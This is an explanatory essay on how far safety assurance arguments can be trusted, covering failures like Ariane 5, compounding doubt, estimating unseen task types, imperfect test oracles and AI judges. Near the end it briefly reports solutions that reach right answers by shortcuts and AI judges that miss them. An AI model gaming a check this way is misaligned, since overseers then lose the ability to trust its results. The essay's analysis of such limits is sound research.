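The first Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4. The unit's software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had left this conversion unprotected because the number always fitted on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

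The navigation unit had met its specification, which didn't include Ariane 5's flight path. A contract could have exposed the mismatch, but only if someone had written down the maximum horizontal velocity as a condition of use and someone else had compared it with the new flight path.

Levels of degradation might also have saved the rocket. The unit could have dropped the failed calculation, which was useful only before lift-off, and kept navigating. Instead, the designers made it shut down and relied on the backup, because they had assumed that an error of this kind would come from a random hardware fault.

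The Boeing 777 upset of 1 August 2005 began with a fault inside a component. One of the aircraft's navigation computers used several accelerometers so that it could keep working if one failed. One failed in 2001, and the computer stopped using it. When another failed during a climb out of Perth, a software error let the computer use the first one again. The computer then sent false acceleration data to the autopilot and flight computers, and the aircraft pitched up, climbed about 3,000 feet and slowed almost to a stall. The crew regained control and returned to Perth.

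The navigation computer was defective, so this was not a case of sound parts making an unsound whole. The incident reveals a weakness in ordered levels, because the computer presented bad data as valid. In Rushby's terms, it was badly degraded but still reported level 0, so any proof about the autopilot would have started from a false premise. An independent source of the same data offers some protection. Rushby cites the incident to make a different point, that so much of a modern aircraft comes from subcontractors that even the company assembling it may not be able to see inside every component.

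Neither accident refutes composition, because one involved a false assumption and the other a broken guarantee. Still, Rushby concedes that compositional assurance may never be fully achievable, though he expects the attempt to make integration simpler and probably cheaper.

### What a small doubt costs

Even if engineers identify every interaction, they will have some doubt about each part. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, calculate how much it matters. Suppose an expert believes that a subsystem's pfd is below *y*, with doubt *x*, and can say nothing more. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

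(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

An expert who believes the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 99.91% confidence in that belief to claim 1 in 1,000. At 99% confidence, the expert could claim only about 1 in 100, because the doubt alone contributes 0.01. The claim can never be smaller than the doubt, however small *y* is.

Experts have used a much looser version of this argument. Sizewell B's primary protection system was originally required to have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient for the plant. Bishop and colleagues recall that the reasoning at one stage seemed to be that people were "reasonably confident" of the stronger figure and could therefore treat the weaker one as true. By the formula, that step would require 99.91% confidence in the stronger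 figure.

A few successful demands can greatly reduce the worst-case chance of failure. With 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005, that chance starts at 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, it falls to 0.00057, because a system that always failed could not have passed any of them. The usual conditions on the task mix and the oracle still apply, and the result covers only the next demand. Finding the chance of surviving the next thousand would require a separate calculation with a different worst case.

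### Adding up ten layers

Suppose an assurance case has ten layers that must all be right, and engineers have 1% doubt about each. Their doubt about the whole case is highest, at 10%, if no two layers would ever be wrong together. If the doubts are independent, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. It falls to 1% only if the layers would always be wrong together.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. One part of a safety case about cyberattacks had only seven components, but they needed about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in that part. They thought this would be extremely difficult, and the full case would have many more components.

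A shared doubt is relatively harmless when every layer has to be right, because it counts only once. It does much more damage when the layers are supposed to back each other up. Suppose any one of several layers is enough to make the system safe, and engineers have 10% doubt about each. Suppose also that every layer relies on the same description of the task mix, which has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that in the worst case all the layers fail if it is. If the other doubts are independent, the total is as follows:

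| Layers | Doubt without a shared assumption | Doubt with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

A fourth layer should reduce the doubt tenfold, but with the shared assumption it hardly changes the total. No number of further layers could bring the total doubt below 1%.

Real layers share assumptions in this way. In avionics, the hazard analysis, the system requirements and the software tests all depend on the expected use of the aircraft. If pilots start using pressure altitude to judge whether they will clear a mountain ridge, the evidence in all three layers may be about the wrong use. Assuming that the system will then always fail is pessimistic, but a milder assumption requires evidence about the new use.

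### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Independence would make backup layers very powerful, so engineers have tried to achieve it by having separate teams write different programs for the same job. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

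Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers who had never worked together made mistakes on the same ones.

Having several programs still helped. The published counts imply that a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed about 37 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. The participants were students working on one small problem, so these ratios don't transfer to reactors or aircraft. But the experiment is strong evidence against assuming that programs fail independently just because separate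 people wrote them.

Later guidance on self-driving vehicles is consistent with this. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends using diverse components without assuming that they fail independently, and basing estimates of the correlation between their failures on experiments where possible. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for a system tested in parts does not assume independence. A new task is a further complication because it may bring more of the inputs that are hard for all the programs.

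### Putting a number on the argument

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole assurance case from confidence in its parts. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 of them by altering the examples their inventors had published, and found that all 12 could produce implausible results.

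Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recount several tests of methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. In one, Graydon and Holloway examined an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. When they cut the confidence that the hazard list was complete from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Another method can average the confidence in separate claims, so claims at 95% and 50% give 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten claims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

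A method could be repaired to pass each of these tests. Graydon and Holloway's broader criticism is harder to answer. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer, and seldom a controlled experiment or a study of past systems.

### The reply in Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) responds to weak arguments by making the reasoning stricter before anyone calculates a number. It keeps Rushby's demand that every step from sub-claims to claim be deductive. Anyone who divides a claim into parts must add a "side-claim" that the division is complete, and support it with evidence. In the Goal Structuring Notation example at the start, "the analysts have identified all the hazards" would become a side-claim instead of an unsupported assumption.

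This helps with composition because the side-claim also has to cover combinations. An argument about two hazards needs a part for each and a third for both occurring together. It may also need a part for a hazard that recurs while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence. Ten hazards have 1,023 possible combinations, counting each one alone, so engineers need a general reason why most combinations are harmless or impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, suggest that evidence of a diligent, well-accepted hazard analysis might support such a side-claim. That is reasonable for a familiar kind of aircraft, but the evidence only shows how people searched, and they may still have missed something.

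Authors and reviewers also search for "defeaters", reasons the argument could fail. Suppose engineers checked a test oracle thoroughly against the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed a little. A reviewer could point out that the oracle was just as likely to pass that check if it is wrong about the changed requirements, so the old result is no evidence about them. The authors then have to find new evidence, change the system, or record the remaining doubt and justify accepting it. A separate team can also write a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe. The search stops when the reviewers are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

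On Ariane 5, a reviewer looking for defeaters might have asked whether any flight path could make the number too large. The method makes reviewers more likely to ask such questions, and a written record of the answers would help the next team that reuses the part. The record would still omit any defeater that no one had thought of.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate overall confidence by multiplying the confidence in each part or adding the doubts. By 2025 they no longer recommended this for general use, because the result was always very low and hardly depended on what the argument said. They now choose a formula according to how the parts support the claim. For three parts with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, the choice makes a large difference:

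| How the parts support the claim | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| All are needed, with nothing known about how the doubts overlap | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61% |
| All are needed, and each makes the next more likely | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | 85% |
| The strongest already covers everything the others do | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and the doubts are independent | 99.7% |

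The 76% also depends on illustrative figures for how strongly each part supports the next, so reviewers who agree on all three percentages could still disagree about whether the overall doubt is 45% or 0.3%.

The new method handles Graydon and Holloway's particular examples fairly well. Reviewers first check the argument's logic, and would reject a case whose hazard list had a 0.01% chance of being complete. They then multiply the combined confidence in the parts by the confidence in the side-claim, so a weak side-claim lowers the result sharply.

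Multiplying confidences can give too low a result, however. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Multiplying this by 90% confidence in the side-claim that they are diverse and independent enough gives 89.55%. But doubt about independence shouldn't lower confidence below the 95% from testing alone. Multiplying would be right for an assumption that both pieces of evidence depend on, such as a correct description of the task mix.

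Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these numbers mostly for comparing arguments and finding weak points, not as the main test of a case. This is sensible, because Graydon and Holloway called for evidence that such numbers are accurate, and nobody has yet provided it.

Assurance 2.0 also calls for nearly complete understanding of how a system works, which is difficult to achieve for a neural network. The 2024 paper mainly covers conventional systems and leaves machine learning to other work. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to a car driven by machine learning, and reports continuing difficulty measuring confidence and handling defeaters in practice. It adds a standard breakdown by development stage and by factors such as people, methods and environment, to make the case more complete. This should reduce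 careless omissions, but it can't establish that the breakdown itself is complete.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Accident reports can't settle the dispute, because they leave out the composed systems that worked. Researchers would learn more by tracking many changes that engineers approved on the basis of contracts and finding the cause of each later problem. A component might have broken its guarantee, or a stated assumption might have been false. Only problems caused by interactions missing from every contract would count directly against composition. If those were rare, engineers would have good reason to trust contracts for similar systems and changes.

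A quicker approach would be an experiment in which researchers write a modular case and a conventional one for the same aircraft, as in the Industrial Avionics Working Group's trial. They could then plant faults, such as a thrust reverser that never requests idle thrust, and count how many the reviewers of each case find. To learn about new tasks, they would need to include faults that appear only in uses the case writers had not considered.

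The confidence figures need a separate check. Researchers could record how sure experts were of many claims and later count how many were false. If the experts' figures are accurate, about one in 100 of the claims they hold with 99% confidence will be false. Checking the 99.91% confidence needed for a pfd of 1 in 1,000 would take far more data. By the formula used for reactor tests, researchers would need about 3,300 claims held with 99.91% confidence, all of which turned out to be true, to support that figure at 95% confidence.

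## Whether the future task mix can be described in advance

Extra layers of protection can't reduce an uncertainty that affects all of them, and uncertainty about how people will use the system often does. Some engineers respond that they can narrow the permitted uses until they can describe them all. Others think that rare and new situations will account for most of the risk wherever the boundary is drawn.

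### Reactors, roads and assistants

Engineers can list nearly everything that might require a reactor trip, because they sort events by their effect on the plant. A pipe can leak because of corrosion or because a crane dropped a load on it, but either way the plant loses coolant and the protection system detects the same drop in pressure. A new cause therefore usually belongs to a known class. Physics limits the number of classes, since the fuel overheats only if it produces too much heat or the coolant carries too little away. The plant also changes slowly, and operators have shared records of failures for decades.

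Analysts can list the right kinds of events and still misjudge their size or frequency. At Fukushima Daiichi, analysts had considered tsunamis but underestimated them. After an earthquake in March 2011, the running reactors shut down as intended. A tsunami much higher than the plant was designed for then flooded the emergency power supplies, and three reactors lost their cooling.

Sorting by effect doesn't work as well for a car that relies on cameras. A mattress and a horse in the road have the same effect, since the car must avoid both, but the car's neural network may recognise one and miss the other. The list would have to cover appearances as well as effects, and also the actions of other road users. A general-purpose assistant would need an even longer list, because users can ask for anything they can put into words.

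ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on this problem, assumes that any list of driving scenarios will be incomplete. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe scenarios to be the standard's novel feature. Developers must evaluate the known scenarios one by one and show by statistical testing that the unknown ones carry little risk, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reviewed the existing methods for generating scenarios automatically and found none that covers the real world completely.

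### Restricting the use until the list is complete

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives an example of how restricting the conditions of use can help. An infrared camera checks whether a worker is near a machine, but it works only if body heat shows through the worker's clothes. Nobody can test every garment, but if the factory limits what its workers wear, the engineers need to test only those clothes.

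This approach is attractive because engineers don't have to predict everything that might happen in the wider world if they can control who and what enters a small part of it. A driverless lorry in a fenced mine encounters few unexpected people or vehicles, and the mine's managers can warn the engineers before bringing in a new type of vehicle.

But restricting the system makes it less useful. Adler and Klaes note that limiting the speed and force of a robot arm reduces both the risk and the amount of work it does. They also describe mobile robots in open yards, which may dodge the wrong way if their engineers didn't anticipate some moving object. An assistant could lose more of its usefulness than a robot would. The airline in the earlier examples could replace its model's free-text box with a button marked "summarise this log". That would prevent most unforeseen tasks, but it would also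 remove most of the reason for buying a general-purpose model.

### Rare events that are common together

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, consider a developer who simulates 10 billion miles of driving using 100 million miles of recorded road data, then checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. Even if nothing goes wrong, the recordings will have missed many events that each happen about once in 100 million miles. Together, some of those events will happen much more often than once in 100 million miles.

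Some invented figures show how. Each group below is ten times rarer than the one above it but contains ten times as many kinds of event:

| Kinds of event in the group | Each kind happens once every | Some event in the group happens every | Kinds still unseen after 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 million miles | 100,000 miles | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 million miles | 100,000 miles | 368 |
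| 10,000 | 1 billion miles | 100,000 miles | 9,048 |

After 100 million recorded miles, the car would still meet a new kind of event about every 79,000 miles. If one in 100 of these events caused a death, the car would have one death every 7.9 million miles, compared with one every 100 million miles or so for American drivers. Recording ten times as much driving would only lengthen the interval between new kinds of event from 79,000 to 272,000 miles.

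Statisticians call a mix like this heavy-tailed. Koopman and Wagner raise the possibility that real roads have such a mix, but they don't measure it. Restriction would help to the extent that it removes whole groups of events. A fence keeps out most cyclists, but a ban on night driving leaves events that can also happen by day, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the tail a practical restriction would remove.

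### Counting the kinds seen only once

Engineers can estimate how much they haven't seen without knowing what it is. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953:

chance that the next demand is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all demands

Suppose the airline sorts 10,000 requests to its model into kinds and finds 40 kinds that occur exactly once. The estimate is 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%, so about one request in 250 will be of a new kind.

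This works because each request in the record can be compared with the other 9,999 as if it were the next to arrive. For 40 of the 10,000 requests, no other request is of the same kind, so those 40 would have been of a new kind. In general, if a kind has probability *p*, its chance of appearing exactly once in *n* requests, divided by *n*, is p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is also the chance that it is absent from *n* − 1 requests and then arrives on the next one.

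The method also gives the right answer for the invented road events. About 1,273 kinds of event would appear exactly once in the 100 million miles, which implies a new kind every 79,000 miles.

How far to trust the 0.4% depends on what the engineers are willing to assume. If another 20 kinds appeared exactly twice, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of √(40 + 2 × 20) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.09 percentage points. A guarantee for every possible fixed mix is much weaker. By a formula from Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

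0.004 + (1 + √2) × √(ln 80 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5%. This is probably far too pessimistic here. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n, which means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 demands. A mix that bad would produce more than 4,000 kinds seen once, not 40.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate the unseen share to within a small percentage of its true value for every mix, however long the record. They constructed pairs of mixes that can produce identical records even though the unseen share is 1.4 times as large in one as in the other. Good and Turing's estimate can be that accurate for heavy-tailed mixes, so it is most dependable in the situation that worries Koopman and Wagner.

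Short records are much less reliable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model was asked 15 times to name an oil-producing ally of the United States. It named six countries, three of them only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer was 3 in 15, or 20%. If one answer had been Qatar instead of Russia, the estimate would have been 7%. The paper's correction moves such estimates towards 50% when answers seen once make up most of the record, but here it only changes 20% to 20.4%.

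The estimate also depends on how people sort the demands. Almost no request will be new if the airline treats every request about a log as one kind, but almost every request will be new if it separates them by aircraft, fault and wording. The sorting should separate demands that the software might handle differently, but it is hard to judge which demands those are when the software is a neural network.

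A single demand can also be new in many ways at once. This problem arose in software testing after *STADS* (2018) proposed treating parts of a program as species to discover. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program whose 100th test enters a long, unexplored branch. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The original method estimates the chance that the next test will reach new code by dividing this number by the number of tests, which gives 10.21, an impossible probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such element. Three of the 100 tests do, so their estimate is 3%. On real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of the original's.

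Even a perfect estimate would give only the chance of a new kind of demand, not the chance that the system fails, because the system may handle some new kinds well and fail on old ones.

### When people or software change the mix

The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently from a mix that stays the same. Suppose the airline's 10,000 requests come from the first month, when mechanics were using the model only for summaries. Then one mechanic finds that it gives plausible repair advice and tells the others, and by the sixth month 5% of requests are about repairs. The 0.4% figure may have been correct for the first month, but no one could have predicted the change from that month's record. A record from before the system existed would be even less useful, because it would contain no requests to the system.

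Software testing shows how large such an error can be. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, and the most popular kind favours variations on inputs that have reached new code. Its chance of finding a particular bug therefore rises as it finds more of these inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for a fixed mix substantially understate the risk for this kind of fuzzer. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early. Mechanics who share their discoveries behave a little like such a fuzzer, though they may explore much more slowly.

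Adaptive software also makes this harder because retraining can change which differences between demands matter. For example, gliders over snow might need to be a separate kind of demand for a new version of the traffic detector but not for the old one. The engineers would then have to sort the old record again, and they might not notice that they need to.

Using only recent demands makes the estimate more current but less precise. The estimate would still come too late to protect the first mechanic who acted on bad repair advice.

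### Dividing a neural network's inputs into cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to estimate a task mix without asking people to name the kinds of task. They divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer. They estimate each cell's share of future use from how densely the collected data lie around it, and its failure rate by testing random points inside it. They then multiply each cell's share by its failure rate and add the results to get the pfd, the chance of a wrong answer.

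In the simplest example, a network classifies points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The network got 1.8% of its test points wrong, but the method estimates its chance of error at 0.49%. Counting all the cells equally would give 0.30%, which is too low because inputs in use fall most often near the boundary between classes, where mistakes tend to occur.

The drop from 1.8% to 0.49% is suspicious. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the network's robustness to small changes. But they also assume that their data represent future use, in which case the ordinary test error should already be a fair estimate. Part of the cause may be the empty cells, where no data point supplies the right answer. The method takes the network's own majority answer there as correct, so a cell that the network always gets wrong counts as almost perfect. The reported 97.5% upper bound is less than 0.001 percentage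 points above the estimate and doesn't account for such mistakes.

Images are much harder to divide. Each image from a simulated underwater vehicle contains 256 × 256 × 3 values, or 196,608, and splitting each value into "high" and "low" would produce 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. Dong and colleagues instead compress each image to eight numbers, estimate the mix from those, and test small regions around a random selection of the collected images. This makes the calculation feasible, but every region surrounds a scene already recorded, so an object unlike the six in the simulated tank would have no region and no weight in the estimated mix.

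The method may be more useful for comparing versions of a network. Dong and colleagues tested it on a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs, training one version of the network to resist small disturbances. That version's average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and their results suggested that gaining resistance while losing precision could make the robot less reliable overall. They list learning the task mix from sparse, complicated data as an unsolved difficulty. Burton (2022) goes further in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, arguing that in automated driving nobody can ever characterise the mix perfectly, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

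### Recognising an unfamiliar input when it arrives

A detector could pass unfamiliar requests to a person or a backup system, even if nobody had listed them in advance. Suppose 40 of the next 10,000 requests are of new kinds, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the familiar ones. Only four new requests get through, which cuts their share from 0.4% to 0.04%. But the people reviewing flagged requests see about 100 false alarms and 36 real ones, and may start to ignore them all.

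The 90% figure has to come from tests on unfamiliar inputs that somebody chose, so it depends on another incomplete list. Detectors can also fail in surprising ways. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the photographs. OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 comparison of dozens of detectors, found that no method was best on every test. The detectors also did noticeably worse when they had to accept familiar objects under changed conditions, such as a different image style, while still rejecting new objects.

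In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that a detector can't in general learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone, particularly when the two kinds of input overlap. They also found conditions under which it can, for example when the two never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the model is flexible enough. Overlap is a problem for the airline, because a repair request can look almost the same as a request for a summary.

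### "Within its defined scope"

Many assurance claims exclude unlisted uses. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a top-level claim for the US Department of Defense, which is that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope".

The clause makes the claim testable, because testers know which conditions to cover and users know which uses the evidence doesn't support. Kapusta and colleagues also ask developers to document foreseeable misuse and monitor the system in service.

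But the clause can also keep the claim true when a car is unsafe. If the car's scope excludes heavy fog, it can drive into a fog bank and crash without making the claim false. A developer could even exclude every condition in which the car fails testing. That would make the claim easier to support, but the roads would be no safer unless the car also stayed out of those conditions.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, correct for this by including out-of-scope use in the failure probability. As in the earlier bound for an untested class, they assume that the system always fails there:

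chance of failure ≤ p_in × (1 − p_out) + p_out

Here p_in is the bound on failures within the scope, and p_out is the chance that a demand falls outside it. Their example is a network that must recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany, missing no more than 0.2%. If the car never leaves that scope, the network can miss up to 148 of 100,000 test images and the test will still support the claim at 99.99% confidence. If 0.05% of demands come from outside the scope, perhaps because Germany redesigns its signs or the car crosses into France, p_in must be no more than about 0.15%, which allows only about 105 misses. If p_out reaches 0.2%, even a test with no misses can't support the claim.

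Assuming certain failure is pessimistic, but it means a developer gains nothing by narrowing the scope on paper, because every excluded condition counts towards p_out unless something keeps the car away from it. The weak point is p_out, which Kläs and colleagues would estimate from fleet data and cautious expert judgement and expect to grow over time. For the airline's model, the 0.4% of requests that are of new kinds would already exceed a 0.2% target if they all counted as out of scope.

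### Comparing forecasts with records

Comparing forecast task mixes with actual ones would test both sides' arguments. Before release, a developer would file a dated list of the kinds of demand it expected, their shares and the rules for sorting them. A year later, people who hadn't seen the forecast would sort a random sample of real demands by the same rules. They would report what share of the sample fit no listed kind, which listed kinds had grown most, and how many of the serious failures came from unlisted kinds. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one demand in 1,000 was unlisted, they would need a sample of about 3,000 with no unlisted demands.

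If restriction works, the share of demands at fenced sites that were not listed in advance should stay small from year to year. If rare kinds of demand dominate, new kinds should keep appearing and should cause a larger share of the serious failures than of the demands. Repeating the comparison after each update would also show how much adaptive software changes the way it is used.

Koopman and Wagner's approach could supply some of these records. They would release a car once the evidence that is practical to gather supports a reasonable expectation of safety, then track near misses and other warning signs on the road. They warn developers not to justify a low initial standard by promising later fixes.

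The sample would need to include requests that the system refused or passed to a person. Otherwise, a filter that rejected half of all requests could make a poor forecast look accurate.

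## What can be claimed when nobody can tell whether an output is right

Most outputs are harder to check than a reactor trip. Suppose the airline's language model processes a year of maintenance logs and attributes an intermittent engine fault to a worn connector. The mechanics asked the model because they couldn't find the cause themselves, so they may not be able to tell whether its answer is right. Even a perfect forecast of the task mix wouldn't help them check it.

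### How an imperfect oracle weakens the bound

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *q* of demands and the oracle notices a fraction *d* of those failures. Suppose also that the oracle never rejects a correct output. Each random test then reveals a failure with probability *qd*, so the chance that *N* tests in a row all look successful is (1 − qd)^N. Setting this equal to α, as for a perfect oracle, gives

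q ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ (N × d)

For 4,605 apparent successes at 99% confidence, the bounds are:

| Share of failures the oracle notices (*d*) | Bound on the pfd |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Possibly 0 | None |

Testers therefore need a lower limit on *d*, which they could get by planting failures and counting how many the oracle detects. If it detects all 30 planted failures, *d* is at least 0.905 at 95% confidence, and the bound on the pfd rises only to 0.0011. The overall confidence is then at least 94%, because the limit on *d* has at most a 5% chance of being wrong and the other limit at most 1%. But this works only if the planted failures resemble the program's real ones, and people tend to plant failures they know how to recognise.

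Debugging also changes *d*. Suppose a program fails on 1% of demands, and the oracle always detects certain kinds of failure, which make up 90% of the total, but never detects the others. If the developers fix everything the oracle detects, the program fails on only 0.1% of demands, but the oracle detects none of the remaining failures, so *d* falls from 0.9 to zero.

### When passing more tests lowers confidence

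Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, showed that a long run of successes can lower a rational expert's confidence in the program as well as in the oracle. In their model, the expert is unsure about the specification, the oracle and the pfd. A correct oracle catches every failure and a defective one catches none. The table shows one expert's beliefs before and after 17,921 tests without a failure. The last row follows from Littlewood and Wright's figures:

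| Belief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The pfd is at most 0.001 | 99.6% | 66.8% |
| The oracle is defective | 0.6% | 46.6% |
| The specification is wrong | 0.4% | 33.3% |
| The program never fails | 0.4% | 34.2% |

This expert initially thought the pfd was probably about 0.0004, which is low enough to support the claim. But a program with that pfd would fail about seven times in 17,921 tests, so seeing no failures was surprising. Either the program was much better than expected or the oracle was missing failures.

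The expert also believed that when the oracle is defective, the specification is usually wrong too, which is reasonable if people build the oracle from the specification. The expert expected a program written to a wrong specification to fail on about a third of demands, so doubt about the oracle was also a reason to doubt the program.

Littlewood and Wright searched numerically for such cases and take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these. Their assumption that a defective oracle passes everything also strengthens the effect. Still, an assessor who expects seven failures and sees none should check the oracle before running more tests.

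Combining tests with formal verification usually helps. In one example, either one alone left 12% doubt, and both together left 4.5%. But in another, adding a successful verification to successful tests reduced confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%, because doubts about the specification affected both kinds of evidence.

The anomaly disappears if the claim is that the program never fails. A perfect program passes every test whether or not the oracle works, so passing a test can't be evidence that the program is imperfect. Rushby takes this as a reason to combine tests with formal methods, which can show that a property always holds. He concedes that the properties these methods prove are generally weak and may have little to do with the system's real requirements.

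### Certificates that a simple program can check

Some outputs can come with a certificate that makes them easy to check, such as a formal proof. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The evidence is about the individual output, so it holds even if the software has recently retrained or nobody foresaw the task.

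In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People can accept the theorem without trusting the agents, but they still have to read what it states, which is that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The case without such a force needed a separate proof.

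Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that judging scientific explanations and new hypotheses often takes more than checking a final answer. Software proofs have a similar limit, because code can match a specification that omits something people need. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls a chemical plant that had installed a central control room. Experienced operators used to notice trouble from a new smell or a change of sound as they walked around, but they couldn't smell or hear these signs from the control room. A proof that the control room displayed every specified reading correctly would not have revealed that they had lost these signs.

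An assurance case could rely on certificates if independent reviewers had tried and failed to write outputs that met the formal statement but were useless or dangerous. The reviewers would need to know the work, because any requirements missing from the statement are likely to be ones that nobody thought to write down.

### Relations between outputs

Testers who don't know the right answer may know how two answers should be related. A program that calculates how much fuel an aircraft needs should give a higher figure for a longer flight, other things being equal. If it gives a lower one, at least one answer is wrong. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing.

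A program that omitted the fuel reserve would pass this test, because its answers would still rise with distance. A tester could catch the omission by checking that doubling the distance less than doubles the total fuel, which should hold if fuel consumption per kilometre is constant and the reserve is fixed. But the tester would probably think of that relation only after thinking of the reserve.

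Two answers can satisfy a relation and both be wrong, so the useful measure is *d* in the formula above, the share of failures that break at least one relation. Engineers could justify relying on a set of relations by measuring *d* on past failures that they didn't use to choose the relations. For the engine diagnosis, they could check that the model gives the same answer when they change the aircraft's registration number. This would expose some errors caused by irrelevant details, but a model that always diagnosed a connector fault would pass.

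### Comparing independent systems

If two systems give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, since even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second system repeats 30% of the first one's mistakes, comparing their answers reveals only the other 70%.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret agreement between AI judges. It uses them to find solutions that reach the right answer to a science problem by a shortcut instead of the analysis the problem was meant to test. On the same 300 solutions, a Gemini judge flagged 26.4%, a Claude judge 25.8% and a GPT-5.2 judge 46.4%. The Gemini and Claude judges agreed closely, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems too hard for them to solve, so two similar judges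 could agree because they missed the same shortcuts.

To rely on comparing the systems' outputs, engineers would need to measure how often the systems make the same mistake on problems with known answers. Those problems would have to be as hard as the ones the systems are used for, because shared mistakes may be much less common on easy problems.

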